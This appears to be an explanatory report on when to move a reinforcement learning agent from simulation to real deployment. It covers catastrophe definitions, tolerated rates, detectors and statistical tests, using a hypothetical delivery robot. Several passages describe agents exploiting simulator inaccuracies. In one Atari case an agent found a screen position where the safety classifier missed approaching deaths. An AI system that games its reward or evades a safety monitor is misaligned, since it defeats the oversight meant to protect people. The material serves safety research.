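# When to Move a Reinforcement Learning Agent from a Simulated Model to the Real World

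## The decision to move from a model to the real world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of choices by trying them and scoring the results. The agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In the standard formulation, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, training is a search for the policy with the largest expected total reward. One run from start to end is an episode, and its length in steps is the horizon, H.

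A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. Its state is its position and speed, its actions are driving, turning and braking, and it earns one point of reward when a parcel arrives. Each episode lasts H = 200 steps. The robot must not fall down the building's open stairwell.

An untrained agent has no information about which actions are good, so it has to try some that look poor to find out. This is called exploration, and it is risky near a stairwell. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among five research problems about accidents. They pointed out that a bad move in an Atari game loses some points, but outside a game it can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it can't leave. Common exploration methods, such as occasionally picking a random action, do nothing to avoid this. Engineers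 often rely on a hard-coded override, like a helicopter that climbs whenever it comes too near the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. One remedy it lists is "simulated exploration", in which the agent learns about danger in a simulation and then follows a more conservative policy in the real world. Some real exploration would probably always be necessary, according to the paper, because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. The paper offers no test for when an agent has learned enough in simulation to start acting in the real world.

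### Simulators and learned models

A model here is any stand-in for the real environment that predicts what follows an action. It takes a state s and an action a and returns either a next state s′ or a probability for each possible next state, usually written T(s′ | s, a).

Engineers build a simulator by hand, usually from physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as an approximation of how the real world moves from state to state and what the robot's sensors report about it. The survey lists many effects that simulators simplify or leave out. For example, battery voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque, joints flex where the simulator treats them as rigid, and friction differs from one patch of floor to the next.

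A learned model is one fitted to recorded data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted a neural network to recorded Minecraft video, then used reinforcement learning to improve a policy on sequences the network generated. Their agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the real game during training. Part of their motive was safety, because running a partly trained robot in the physical world is often dangerous.

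A simulator is wrong where its builders simplified, while a learned model is likely to be wrong where its training data are thin. Those data often include few catastrophes because, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, people usually collect them under safe, controlled conditions. A log of careful drives around the office may contain no falls, so a network fitted to it would have no example of what happens at the top stair.

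### What "offline-to-online" means

Much of the relevant literature goes by the name "offline-to-online" reinforcement learning, and the name has at least two meanings.

In the more common one, "offline" refers to a fixed dataset. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as

$$\pi_N = A_{\text{on}}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}, \pi_0)$$

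Here π₀ is a policy that an earlier algorithm produced from the dataset D, and A_on is a second algorithm that improves π₀ over N rounds of interaction with the environment M. The data in D also came from M, so the environment stays the same throughout. The process need not involve a model.

In the other meaning, "offline" refers to training in a model and "online" to acting in reality. A figure in *Real-is-Sim* (2025), a paper on keeping a simulator synchronised with a physical robot, labels its columns this way. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) combines both meanings, calling learning offline if it happens in a simulator or from a fixed dataset. The overview table in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) groups interaction with a simulator with interaction with the physical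 system and uses "offline RL" only for learning from a fixed dataset, so an agent practising in a simulator is not offline in that paper.

From here on, "transfer" means letting a policy trained in any kind of model choose actions in the real environment.

The meanings overlap when the model is learned from the fixed dataset. *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) fits a model to a static dataset and trains a policy partly on episodes that the model generates. It then runs the policy in the environment one episode at a time, adds each new episode to the dataset, and uses the enlarged dataset to update both the model and the policy. The first of those episodes is both the start of online fine-tuning and a transfer, although the environment in these experiments was a simulated robot arm, so no hardware was at risk. When there is no model, someone still has to decide whether to deploy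 a policy trained on old data, and the evidence is poorer. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that such a policy can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, and that estimates of its quality from recorded data are generally too unreliable to determine which policy to deploy.

### The model rate and the real rate

A catastrophic state is one whose harm is too great to accept as a cost of learning. For the robot it is the bottom of the stairwell. The catastrophe rate of a policy is the share of episodes in which the policy enters such a state. If C is the set of catastrophic states, then

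$$p_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \Pr(\text{policy } \pi \text{ enters } C \text{ within } H \text{ steps, in the model})$$

and p_real(π) is the same probability in the real environment. These are the model rate and the real rate.

Aljalbout and colleagues draw a closely related distinction in robotics. They separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in the two. They define the performance gap as the absolute difference in expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. This definition has two weaknesses when the goal is to avoid catastrophes. First, the absolute value hides the direction of the error. A robot that falls more often in the simulator than in the building inconveniences its developers, but one that falls more often in the building can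 hurt people. Second, rare events barely change expected reward. Suppose every episode ends in a delivery, worth 1, or in a fall, worth −1. A policy that falls once in 1,000 episodes averages 0.998, and one that falls ten times as often averages 0.98, a difference too small to see on most training charts.

The model rate is easy to measure. In one set of simulated runs, As and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in 8,192 parallel copies of its environment, and a simulated fall damages nothing. On hardware, episodes run in real time, and in their experiments a person had to reset the robot after each one. Counting catastrophes in the real environment also requires letting them happen. The decision-maker can therefore gather as much evidence as they like about the model rate, but needs an argument for inferring the real rate from it.

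The delivery robot's owners will accept a real rate of at most 1 fall in 1,000 episodes, so the tolerated rate is 0.001. With 200 steps to an episode, that is roughly one fall in 200,000 steps. The owners also want 95% confidence, meaning that if a policy's real rate is above 0.001, their approval procedure should approve it at most 5 times in 100.

### When to stop training, and whether the policy may act

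People often train a policy until its score in the simulator stops rising, then try it on the robot. This treats ending training and moving to the real world as one decision, but they need separate tests, both fixed in advance. A stopping rule determines whether to end training in the model, and a transfer rule determines whether a policy may act in the real environment. Evidence from the model can be enough to judge whether more of the same training is worthwhile, and several published stopping rules work this way. A transfer rule depends on how the policy performs in the real environment, so it also requires evidence about how wrong the model is.

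As and colleagues trained two policies for a four-legged robot, one in 128 simulated environments and one in 8,192, with the physical parameters varied between environments. Both policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in fewer environments was less stable and earned significantly less reward. A rule based only on the simulated score would have treated the two alike. This is a single comparison on one robot, and it measured reward, not catastrophes, but it shows that policies with equal scores in simulation can behave differently in the real world.

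The two rules can disagree in either direction. For example, the delivery robot might go a million simulated episodes without a fall in a simulator whose floors are always dry. Training should then end under the stopping rule, but the transfer rule should still prevent deployment if the building's cleaners mop near the stairs. The remedy is a model that includes wet floors, since more training in the old one would only produce more evidence about dry floors.

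The opposite case is a policy that is far from finished but always keeps three metres away from the stairwell. It delivers parcels slowly and by roundabout routes, but it may be safe enough to act, and every episode it completes yields real data. In a similar approach, As and colleagues restricted the speeds they commanded from a four-legged robot in simulation and left the wider range for it to learn on the physical machine. They did this to demonstrate learning on hardware, not for safety.

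A pass under the transfer rule applies only to the policy that was tested. If the agent keeps learning after transfer, within a few updates it will be running a different, untested policy. Bozkurt and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a policy worse, with results that varied by algorithm and even by starting state. On all three robots that As and colleagues used, a standard fine-tuning set-up was too unstable to improve on the policy from simulation.

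### The costs of moving too early and too late

Those three robots are also fairly typical of early transfers. Each policy had solved its task in simulation but did worse on hardware. A robot arm found the cube and reached for it, but often failed to grasp it. A remote-controlled race car that parked neatly in the simulator often overshot the real parking spot. These failures led only to a dropped cube and a badly parked toy, but a robot that overshot at the edge of a stairwell would fall. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a failed transfer can endanger the robot, its surroundings and any person nearby. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* that failed transfers waste money and training time. They also mention fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but only in passing and without tracing the crashes to simulator errors.

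The problems caused by moving too late are easier to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. The most obvious is wasted computation. When As and colleagues raised the number of training updates per step of simulated experience from 4 to 128, performance improved up to a point that depended on the task. Beyond that point, training took much longer for little benefit.

An agent kept in simulation also misses data that it could collect only in the real world. The arm's trouble with the cube came mainly from contact between gripper and cube that the simulator did not model, and from differences between rendered and real camera images. More practice in the same simulator could not have corrected either problem. About ten minutes of training on the real arm, including resets, brought it to an almost perfect success rate. This result does not carry over directly to the delivery robot, because the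 arm could safely fail dozens of times and had people standing by. But it shows how much a little real experience can help when the model is wrong about something specific. Real experience is also scarce. Bozkurt and colleagues treat it as a fixed budget in which each episode is used either to evaluate a policy or to improve it, and an owner who delays transfer postpones both.

Finally, delaying the move to the real world can make the agent less safe. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy can do very well in simulation by taking advantage of the simulator's inaccuracies, which is known as model exploitation. The longer an agent trains in simulation, the more chances it has to find these inaccuracies.

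For the delivery robot, these losses are far from equal. Its owners can recover from wasted computing time and a late start, but they can't undo a fall down a stairwell, possibly onto somebody. That is a reason to lean towards waiting, if the time is used to lower the real rate or improve the evidence about it. Another month of training with the wrong floor friction may leave the real rate unchanged or raise it.

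## Defining catastrophic states and setting a tolerated rate

Reinforcement learning normally adds good and bad outcomes together, so enough deliveries can make up for a fall. Suppose a delivery earns the robot 1 point and a fall costs it 100. A reckless policy that falls once in 200 episodes and delivers in the other 199 averages 0.495 points per episode. A timid policy that never falls but delivers only 40% of the time averages 0.4, so the reckless policy scores higher. The owners would not accept the falls for any number of extra deliveries. They should therefore report each policy's catastrophe rate and its average reward in episodes without a catastrophe separately, and never combine them.

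The obvious alternative is a bigger penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how big it has to be when each action has only one possible result. After entering an unsafe state, their agent stays there and loses C points at every step. Suppose other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, and an unavoidable violation arrives within H* steps. Then the best policy never takes an unsafe action as long as

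$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10 and about 1.73 when H* is 100. A longer delay lets the agent collect more reward before the violation.

This result concerns the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested large penalties on agents learning Atari games. In Pong, they defined moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe and set the penalty above anything the agent could earn in an episode. The agent never stopped moving the paddle there. In a related run, software blocked the forbidden moves, but a penalised agent still attempted them 0.012 times per episode, twelve times the delivery robot's tolerated rate. With learning switched off, the rate dropped to 0.003. Saunders and colleagues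 concluded that the network kept forgetting a danger that had become rare in its training data.

### Written conditions, human labels and classifiers

The simplest way to specify a catastrophe is to write a condition on the state, such as "the robot's base is more than 10 centimetres below the corridor floor". A simulator that tracks height can check this at every step with little computation. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can write such a condition, and theirs are short. In one task the simulated robot must not fall over, and in another its head must not touch the ground. However, a written condition misses any catastrophe its author forgot to include. The condition above, for example, would miss a robot that stops with its front wheels over the top stair and tips its parcel onto somebody below.

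People can recognise many harms that they would struggle to define. Saunders and colleagues relied on the human overseer's judgement rather than a formal definition, counting an action as catastrophic if the overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame. The researchers estimated the time this required by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Live oversight takes longer as the policy gets safer, because catastrophes become rarer. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. At the delivery robot's tolerated rate of one fall in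 200,000 steps, it would take 222 days.

The usual way to reduce labelling work is to train a classifier on a limited set of labels and let it label the rest. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, did this for a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, where the failure was spilling the sweets. A spill is easy to see in a photograph but hard to express in distances and angles, so they trained the classifier on a learned model's compressed representations of images labelled safe or unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure after training by supplying an example image.

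A classifier reproduces the mistakes in its labels. Saunders and colleagues used one to block an agent's fatal moves in the Atari game Road Runner, but it let too many deaths through. They spent 20 minutes correcting errors among its 20,000 training frames, and after retraining, the agent's death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A classifier can also detect only failures that the sensors pick up. For example, the labels in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) mark only visible hazards.

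If the simulator computes height, a written condition is enough to detect when the delivery robot falls. A learned model that generates camera images has no height variable, so the owners would need a classifier to detect falls and would have to allow for the ones it misses.

### Where the boundary belongs

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that were "locally avoidable", meaning the agent could still prevent them at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. The mistake that loses a point, however, may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. An overseer therefore needs no skill at Pong to keep the paddle out of the zone, but would need a lot to prevent lost points.

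A moving robot needs room to brake, so a fall down a stairwell can become unavoidable before the robot reaches the edge. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, define the opposite, a viable state, as one from which some policy can stay safe forever. An engineer can often list the violations but not the irrecoverable states, since those depend on how the environment responds to each action.

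Nakamura and colleagues find the irrecoverable states by working backwards from the failures. Let ℓ(s) be a function that is negative when s is a failure, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a. They look for a function V that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

V(s) is negative if s is a failure, or if even the best action leads to a state where V is negative. In the Skittles task, V is already negative just after a hard pull on the bottom of the bag, before any sweets are on the table.

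Suppose the delivery robot heads towards the stairwell at 1 metre per second and each step lasts half a second. On a dry floor it can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre and two steps to stop. A wet floor allows only a quarter of that braking, so it needs 2 metres and eight steps. The owners should set the boundary for the worst floor they expect, which puts it 2 metres from the edge at that speed and closer at lower speeds. A simulator with only dry floors would put the boundary half a metre from the edge, too close for the robot to stop on a wet floor.

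They should also count an episode as catastrophic once the robot crosses this boundary. Otherwise, a robot that starts to slide at step 198 counts as safe because the episode ends before it falls. On dry floors, this rule also counts some robots that would have stopped in time, but this errs on the side of caution.

A learned model's predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, because each prediction is the starting point for the next and the errors build up. Thomas and colleagues tried looking 5 and 10 steps ahead, and 10 worked slightly better.

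"Unavoidable" is harder to define when the results of actions are partly random. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) works backwards from the last step and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or already marked state. This definition is very strict. If the robot's brakes can fail at any time, almost every state in the corridor might be marked, however slowly the robot moves. The owners would probably need a cut-off for the chance of a fall instead.

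### ReQueST: labelling hypothetical behaviour

Labels from real behaviour have an awkward requirement: somebody or something has to get close to the danger first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had the user label synthetic behaviour instead. Their algorithm, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record behaviour in the environment and fit a model to it, covering both the likely starting states and the dynamics, meaning what follows each action. Reddy and colleagues recorded random actions, and noted that safe demonstrations by an expert could replace them.
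2. Use the model to generate hypothetical episodes.
3. Ask the user to label each step of these episodes as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a reward model, here a group of neural networks that predict the user's labels. Go back to step 2 until the reward model converges.
5. Deploy an agent that uses the dynamics model to predict where its actions lead and the reward model to choose among them.

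Random episodes would waste much of the user's time, so in step 2 the algorithm searches for an episode τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J(τ) measures how informative the episode would be, p(τ) is its probability under the model, and λ sets the balance between the two. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J. The first favours episodes on which the networks disagree, and the second favours episodes unlike those already labelled. The third favours high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The fourth favours low predicted reward and supplies examples of danger, which ordinary recordings rarely contain. In a car-racing game, removing the fourth version hurt performance the most.

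In a simple navigation task, the agent trained from one corner of a square and was then deployed from the opposite corner, with a trap between it and the goal. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from labels on real episodes failed 75% of the time.

The test favoured ReQueST in several ways. Reddy and colleagues placed the trap where the competing methods would rarely encounter it in training. The "user" was a program that answered from the true reward function, and the researchers wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did about as well as the other methods or worse.

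ReQueST moved the agent to the real environment once the reward model had converged, meaning that further labels barely changed its predictions, and the user was satisfied with the model's outputs. This is a reasonable rule for deciding when to stop labelling, but it does not take the policy's catastrophe rate into account. A robot's reward model could classify every stair correctly, and the robot could still slide over the edge because it planned with the wrong floor friction. Reddy and colleagues measured how often the agent crashed only after deploying it.

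### The 3D test with human feedback

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent saw low-resolution first-person images and had 900 steps to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the task it could fall off the edge of the arena, and in the other it had to avoid touching blocks that controlled its reward signal. Each version came in three sizes.

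Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours recording 15,000 exploratory episodes, under instructions to stay out of danger. Another 10 person-hours went into drawing 700 "reward sketches", which are curves drawn alongside a short clip to score every moment. The people drawing them were told to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so these labels put the boundary before the fall.

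In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a conventional algorithm. Even in its best case, the conventional agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while recording, and leaving out those recordings made no significant difference to the agent's safety afterwards. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with three for the conventional agent and one for an agent moving at random.

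This is stronger evidence than the navigation task provides, because people supplied the data and the labels. But the "real" environment was a simulated 3D world, and "3 to 20 times fewer" compares total falls during training, whereas an owner needs to know how often the finished policy falls.

Rahtz and colleagues wrote in an appendix that one could, in principle, judge readiness by running the agent in the learned model to see whether it is competent and safe. Their model was not good enough for this because it did not stay coherent over a whole episode or match the environment closely. Instead, they inspected the data, the dynamics model and the reward model separately. They chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" environment, which they acknowledged nobody could do in a real-world application.

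They also pointed out that some dangers have no warning zone for people to label. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant.

### From exposure and harm to a tolerated rate

The tolerated rate has to be above zero, even if a catastrophe is never worth accepting, because any robot that is switched on has some chance of falling and no finite number of test episodes can prove that the rate is zero. The tolerated rate is a limit on the risk that remains, and making more deliveries is not a reason to raise it.

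The rate needs a unit. If the chance of a catastrophe is q at every step, independently of the other steps, the chance over an episode of H steps is

$$p = 1 - (1 - q)^H \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - (1 - p)^{1/H}$$

For the delivery robot, q is about 5 in a million per step. Over 400-step episodes, that gives about 2 falls in 1,000 episodes, so a team that trains on short episodes and deploys on long ones has to convert between per-step and per-episode rates. A per-step rate can sound negligible even when the per-episode rate does not. The Pong agent attempted about 1 catastrophe per 100,000 frames, which was about 1 per 100 episodes.

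The formula spreads the risk evenly across steps, but the delivery robot's risk is concentrated near the stairwell. If the robot passes the stairwell during only 10 of its 200 steps, each of those steps can carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000. A new route that passes the stairwell twice would then roughly double the rate per episode, even if it had no more steps than the old one.

The number of real episodes matters even more. Over N episodes, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1 in 1,000, that comes to 39% over 500 episodes, which is 25 days of work at 20 deliveries a day. The owners should start from the total risk they can accept over the planned period, R, and work back to the rate:

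$$p_{\text{tolerated}} = 1 - (1 - R)^{1/N}$$

| Planned real episodes | Chance of at least one fall at 1 in 1,000 | Rate that keeps this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 1 in 975 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 9,750 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1 in 97,500 |

R in turn depends on the harm. Suppose 1 fall in 50 would hit somebody, and the owners will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of that over 500 episodes. They can then tolerate hitting somebody in at most 2 episodes in a million, and so a fall in at most 1 in 10,000. If they close the stairs to people, a fall would wreck only the robot and the parcel, so they could accept more risk. The delivery robot's tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore defensible for a first trial of about 50 episodes with the stairs closed. For a longer run, or with people on the stairs, the owners need a stricter rate or a barrier.

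### Falls that the detector misses

The tolerated rate applies to every fall, but the owners can count only the falls that their detector finds, whether it is a written condition or a classifier. If the detector misses a share m of falls, the detected rate is (1 − m) times the true rate, so the limit on detected falls must be (1 − m) times the tolerated rate. With a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 episodes and a detector that misses 20% of falls, that limit is 0.8 in 1,000, or 8 in 10,000. Finding 9 falls in 10,000 simulated episodes would exceed it, because 9 detected falls imply about 11 actual falls. The limit should be lower still to allow for chance variation in the count.

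The owners also need evidence for the 20%. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) limit misses with a method called conformal calibration. The detector gives a danger score to each of n unsafe examples not used in training, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. If the detector flags everything at or above the threshold, the chance that it misses a new unsafe example is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the method requires at least 19 examples, and with 99 recorded falls the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

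The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the owners might have drawn, so the result for any particular set can be worse. It also depends on new falls resembling the calibration ones, and training can make them differ. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level for more points. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier apparently failed to recognise an approaching death, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no protection. A miss rate measured on staged falls may therefore understate the trained policy's miss rate. The owners should also have people check a sample of that policy's unflagged episodes.

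A lower threshold catches more falls but flags more safe behaviour. Mootz and colleagues proved that some of these false alarms are unavoidable if the detector's input leaves out information that separates safe behaviour from unsafe. They grouped similar situations and actions into cells and considered detectors that give the same output for everything in a cell. To catch every recorded hazard, such a detector has to flag every safe example that shares a cell with a hazard. If wet and dry floors look the same on the robot's camera, a detector that relies on the camera will treat them alike.

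Because nearly all episodes are safe, false alarms can outnumber detected falls even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the detector flags 0.5% of safe episodes, 1,000 episodes at the tolerated rate produce about five false alarms and 0.8 detected falls. A person can review those six or so recordings in a few minutes and discard the false alarms. The limit of 0.8 in 1,000 then applies to the remaining falls.

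## Measuring the catastrophe rate inside the model

With a definition of a fall and a limit of 1 in 1,000 episodes, the delivery robot's owners can test a policy in the model as follows:

1. Freeze the policy. Learning stops, and the owners save the network along with the method it uses to pick actions.
2. Fix the distribution of start states. For the robot, this covers the starting position, the parcel's weight and the state of the floor, in the proportions the owners expect in the building.
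3. Choose a number of episodes, n, and run them independently, each with a newly drawn start state and new random numbers.
4. Count the episodes with a fall, k.
5. Use n and k to compute an upper confidence bound on the model rate, and compare it with the limit.

Episodes can easily fail to be independent. If falls depend mainly on the floor plan, 3,000 episodes spread over 30 floor plans give much less information about the fall rate than 3,000 episodes on 3,000 plans. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, a second run from the same start state gives the same result.

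The bound applies only to the model rate, and the real rate may be higher if the model is wrong.

### Runs without a fall

If a policy's model rate is p, one episode is free of falls with probability 1 − p, and n independent episodes are all free of falls with probability (1 − p)^n. The owners want a policy with a rate above 0.001 to pass at most 5% of the time. Worse policies are less likely to pass, so it is enough to check a policy exactly at the limit:

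$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

If a policy completes 2,995 episodes without a fall, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its fall rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other small limits, the number of episodes needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A run of 1,000 episodes without a fall is much weaker evidence, because a policy that averages one fall in 1,000 episodes will complete 1,000 without falling 37% of the time.

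The 95% means that the test rejects a policy over the limit at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If the owners tested 100 policies that were all slightly over the limit, about five would pass, and all five would be unsafe.

If the detector misses 20% of falls, the limit for detected falls drops to 0.8 in 1,000, so the owners need 3,744 episodes without a detected fall.

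### Runs with some falls

A test that allows no falls rejects many acceptable policies. A policy that falls once in 2,000 episodes, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The owners can instead run more episodes and allow a few falls, using the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, define it as the highest rate e at which k or fewer failures would still have probability β or more:

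$$\max\left\{e : \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} e^{j}(1-e)^{n-j} \ge \beta\right\}$$

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05. When k = 0, the sum is just (1 − e)^n, as in the calculation above. The table shows how many episodes the owners need for each number of falls they allow, and how often two acceptable policies would pass.

| Falls allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing at 1 fall in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 fall in 10,000 |
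|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 99% |

A policy only twice as safe as the limit is therefore more likely to fail each of these tests than to pass it. A policy will pass reliably only if it is several times safer than the limit or the test is much longer.

The owners have to choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 episodes, see one fall, and decide to continue to 4,742. This gives a policy exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

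### Repeated testing

The same problem is worse when the owners test the policy after every round of training. Suppose they do this 20 times, and each version has a rate just over 1 in 1,000. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The owners would then deploy a version that passed by luck. The 64% applies to versions just over the limit. If the versions fall twice in 1,000 episodes on average, the chance that at least one passes is only about 5%.

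The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each can have a 0.25% chance of passing an unacceptable policy, and the total chance can't exceed 5% even if the checks are not independent. Each check then requires ln 0.0025 / ln 0.999, or 5,989, clean episodes. That is only about twice as many as before, so there is little reason to skip the correction if the simulator is fast.

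If the owners don't know how many checks they will need, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving. The total stays below 5% no matter how many checks they run. The first check takes 3,688 clean episodes, and each later one takes about 693 more than the one before. Every check needs newly drawn episodes, since a policy retrained on its failures in one test may have learned to handle only those cases.

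A sequential test lets the owners watch the results of one frozen policy continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates. Let p₀ be the limit, 0.001, and q a rate the owners hope for, such as 0.0001. After n episodes with k falls, they compute

$$L = \left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

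L starts at 1. Each clean episode raises it by about 0.09%, and each fall divides it by 10. If the policy's rate is at or above the limit, L does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The owners can therefore approve the policy as soon as L reaches 20. Without falls, this takes 3,327 episodes, 332 more than the fixed test, and each fall adds about 2,557. If they run a separate sequential test on each of 20 policies, the threshold for each must be 400.

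### Why the policy must be frozen

None of these calculations hold if the policy keeps learning during the test, because the episodes then come from many policies with different catastrophe rates. Saunders and colleagues measured how large this effect can be.

A person overseeing the researchers' Atari agents replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The researchers used the recorded decisions to train a blocker, a classifier that predicts which actions would be catastrophic and replaces them. They set its threshold to minimise missed catastrophes, accepting more false alarms. The blocker then took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours of the agents' training.

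Besides Pong and Road Runner, the researchers tested this on Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well, but the blocker failed to prevent some deaths in Road Runner. The Pong blocker also prevented all catastrophes by other agents, including an agent the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

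Because the blocker prevented the harm, Saunders and colleagues could keep counting the catastrophes the Pong agent attempted. Long after it had mastered the game, the agent still attempted one in about 1% of episodes. Forgetting was one possible cause. Another was that the agent's policy was stochastic, meaning it drew each action at random from a set of probabilities, so it could occasionally draw a bad one. To separate the two causes, the researchers tested all four combinations of a stochastic or deterministic policy with learning on or off. They made the policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action, and stopped learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

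| Policy | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Deterministic | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the agent was learning, the measured catastrophe rate was higher without the randomness than with it. The rate fell only when learning stopped. For the stochastic policy, the drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is a little over two standard errors, which would be fairly weak evidence alone, but the drop from 0.079 to 0 for the deterministic policy is much clearer. The researchers also found that the probability the trained network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, so a test that found no catastrophes with one day's network would be very weak evidence that the next day's network was safe.

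Freezing the policy makes its catastrophe rate measurable, but the rate may still be too high. The frozen stochastic policy attempted 3 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes, three times the delivery robot's limit. The frozen deterministic policy attempted none, but the table gives no episode counts, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on its rate. A hundred episodes without an attempted catastrophe, for example, would rule out only rates above about 3%. The difference between the two frozen policies is also a reason to test the robot with the same method of picking actions that it will use in the building.

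The owners can't assume that a version trained for another week is at least as safe as the one they tested. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) ran 50 versions of a simulated humanoid, taken from different points in its training, for 160,000 episodes each. The humanoid had to stand without falling. Its failure rate did not improve steadily with training, and the final version was not the most reliable.

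### Searching for rare failures

Counting requires more episodes as the limit gets stricter. For 5,000 deliveries, with a tolerated rate of 1 in 97,500, the owners need about 292,000 episodes without a catastrophe. The median humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, they needed more than 300,000 test episodes, which was more than they had used for training.

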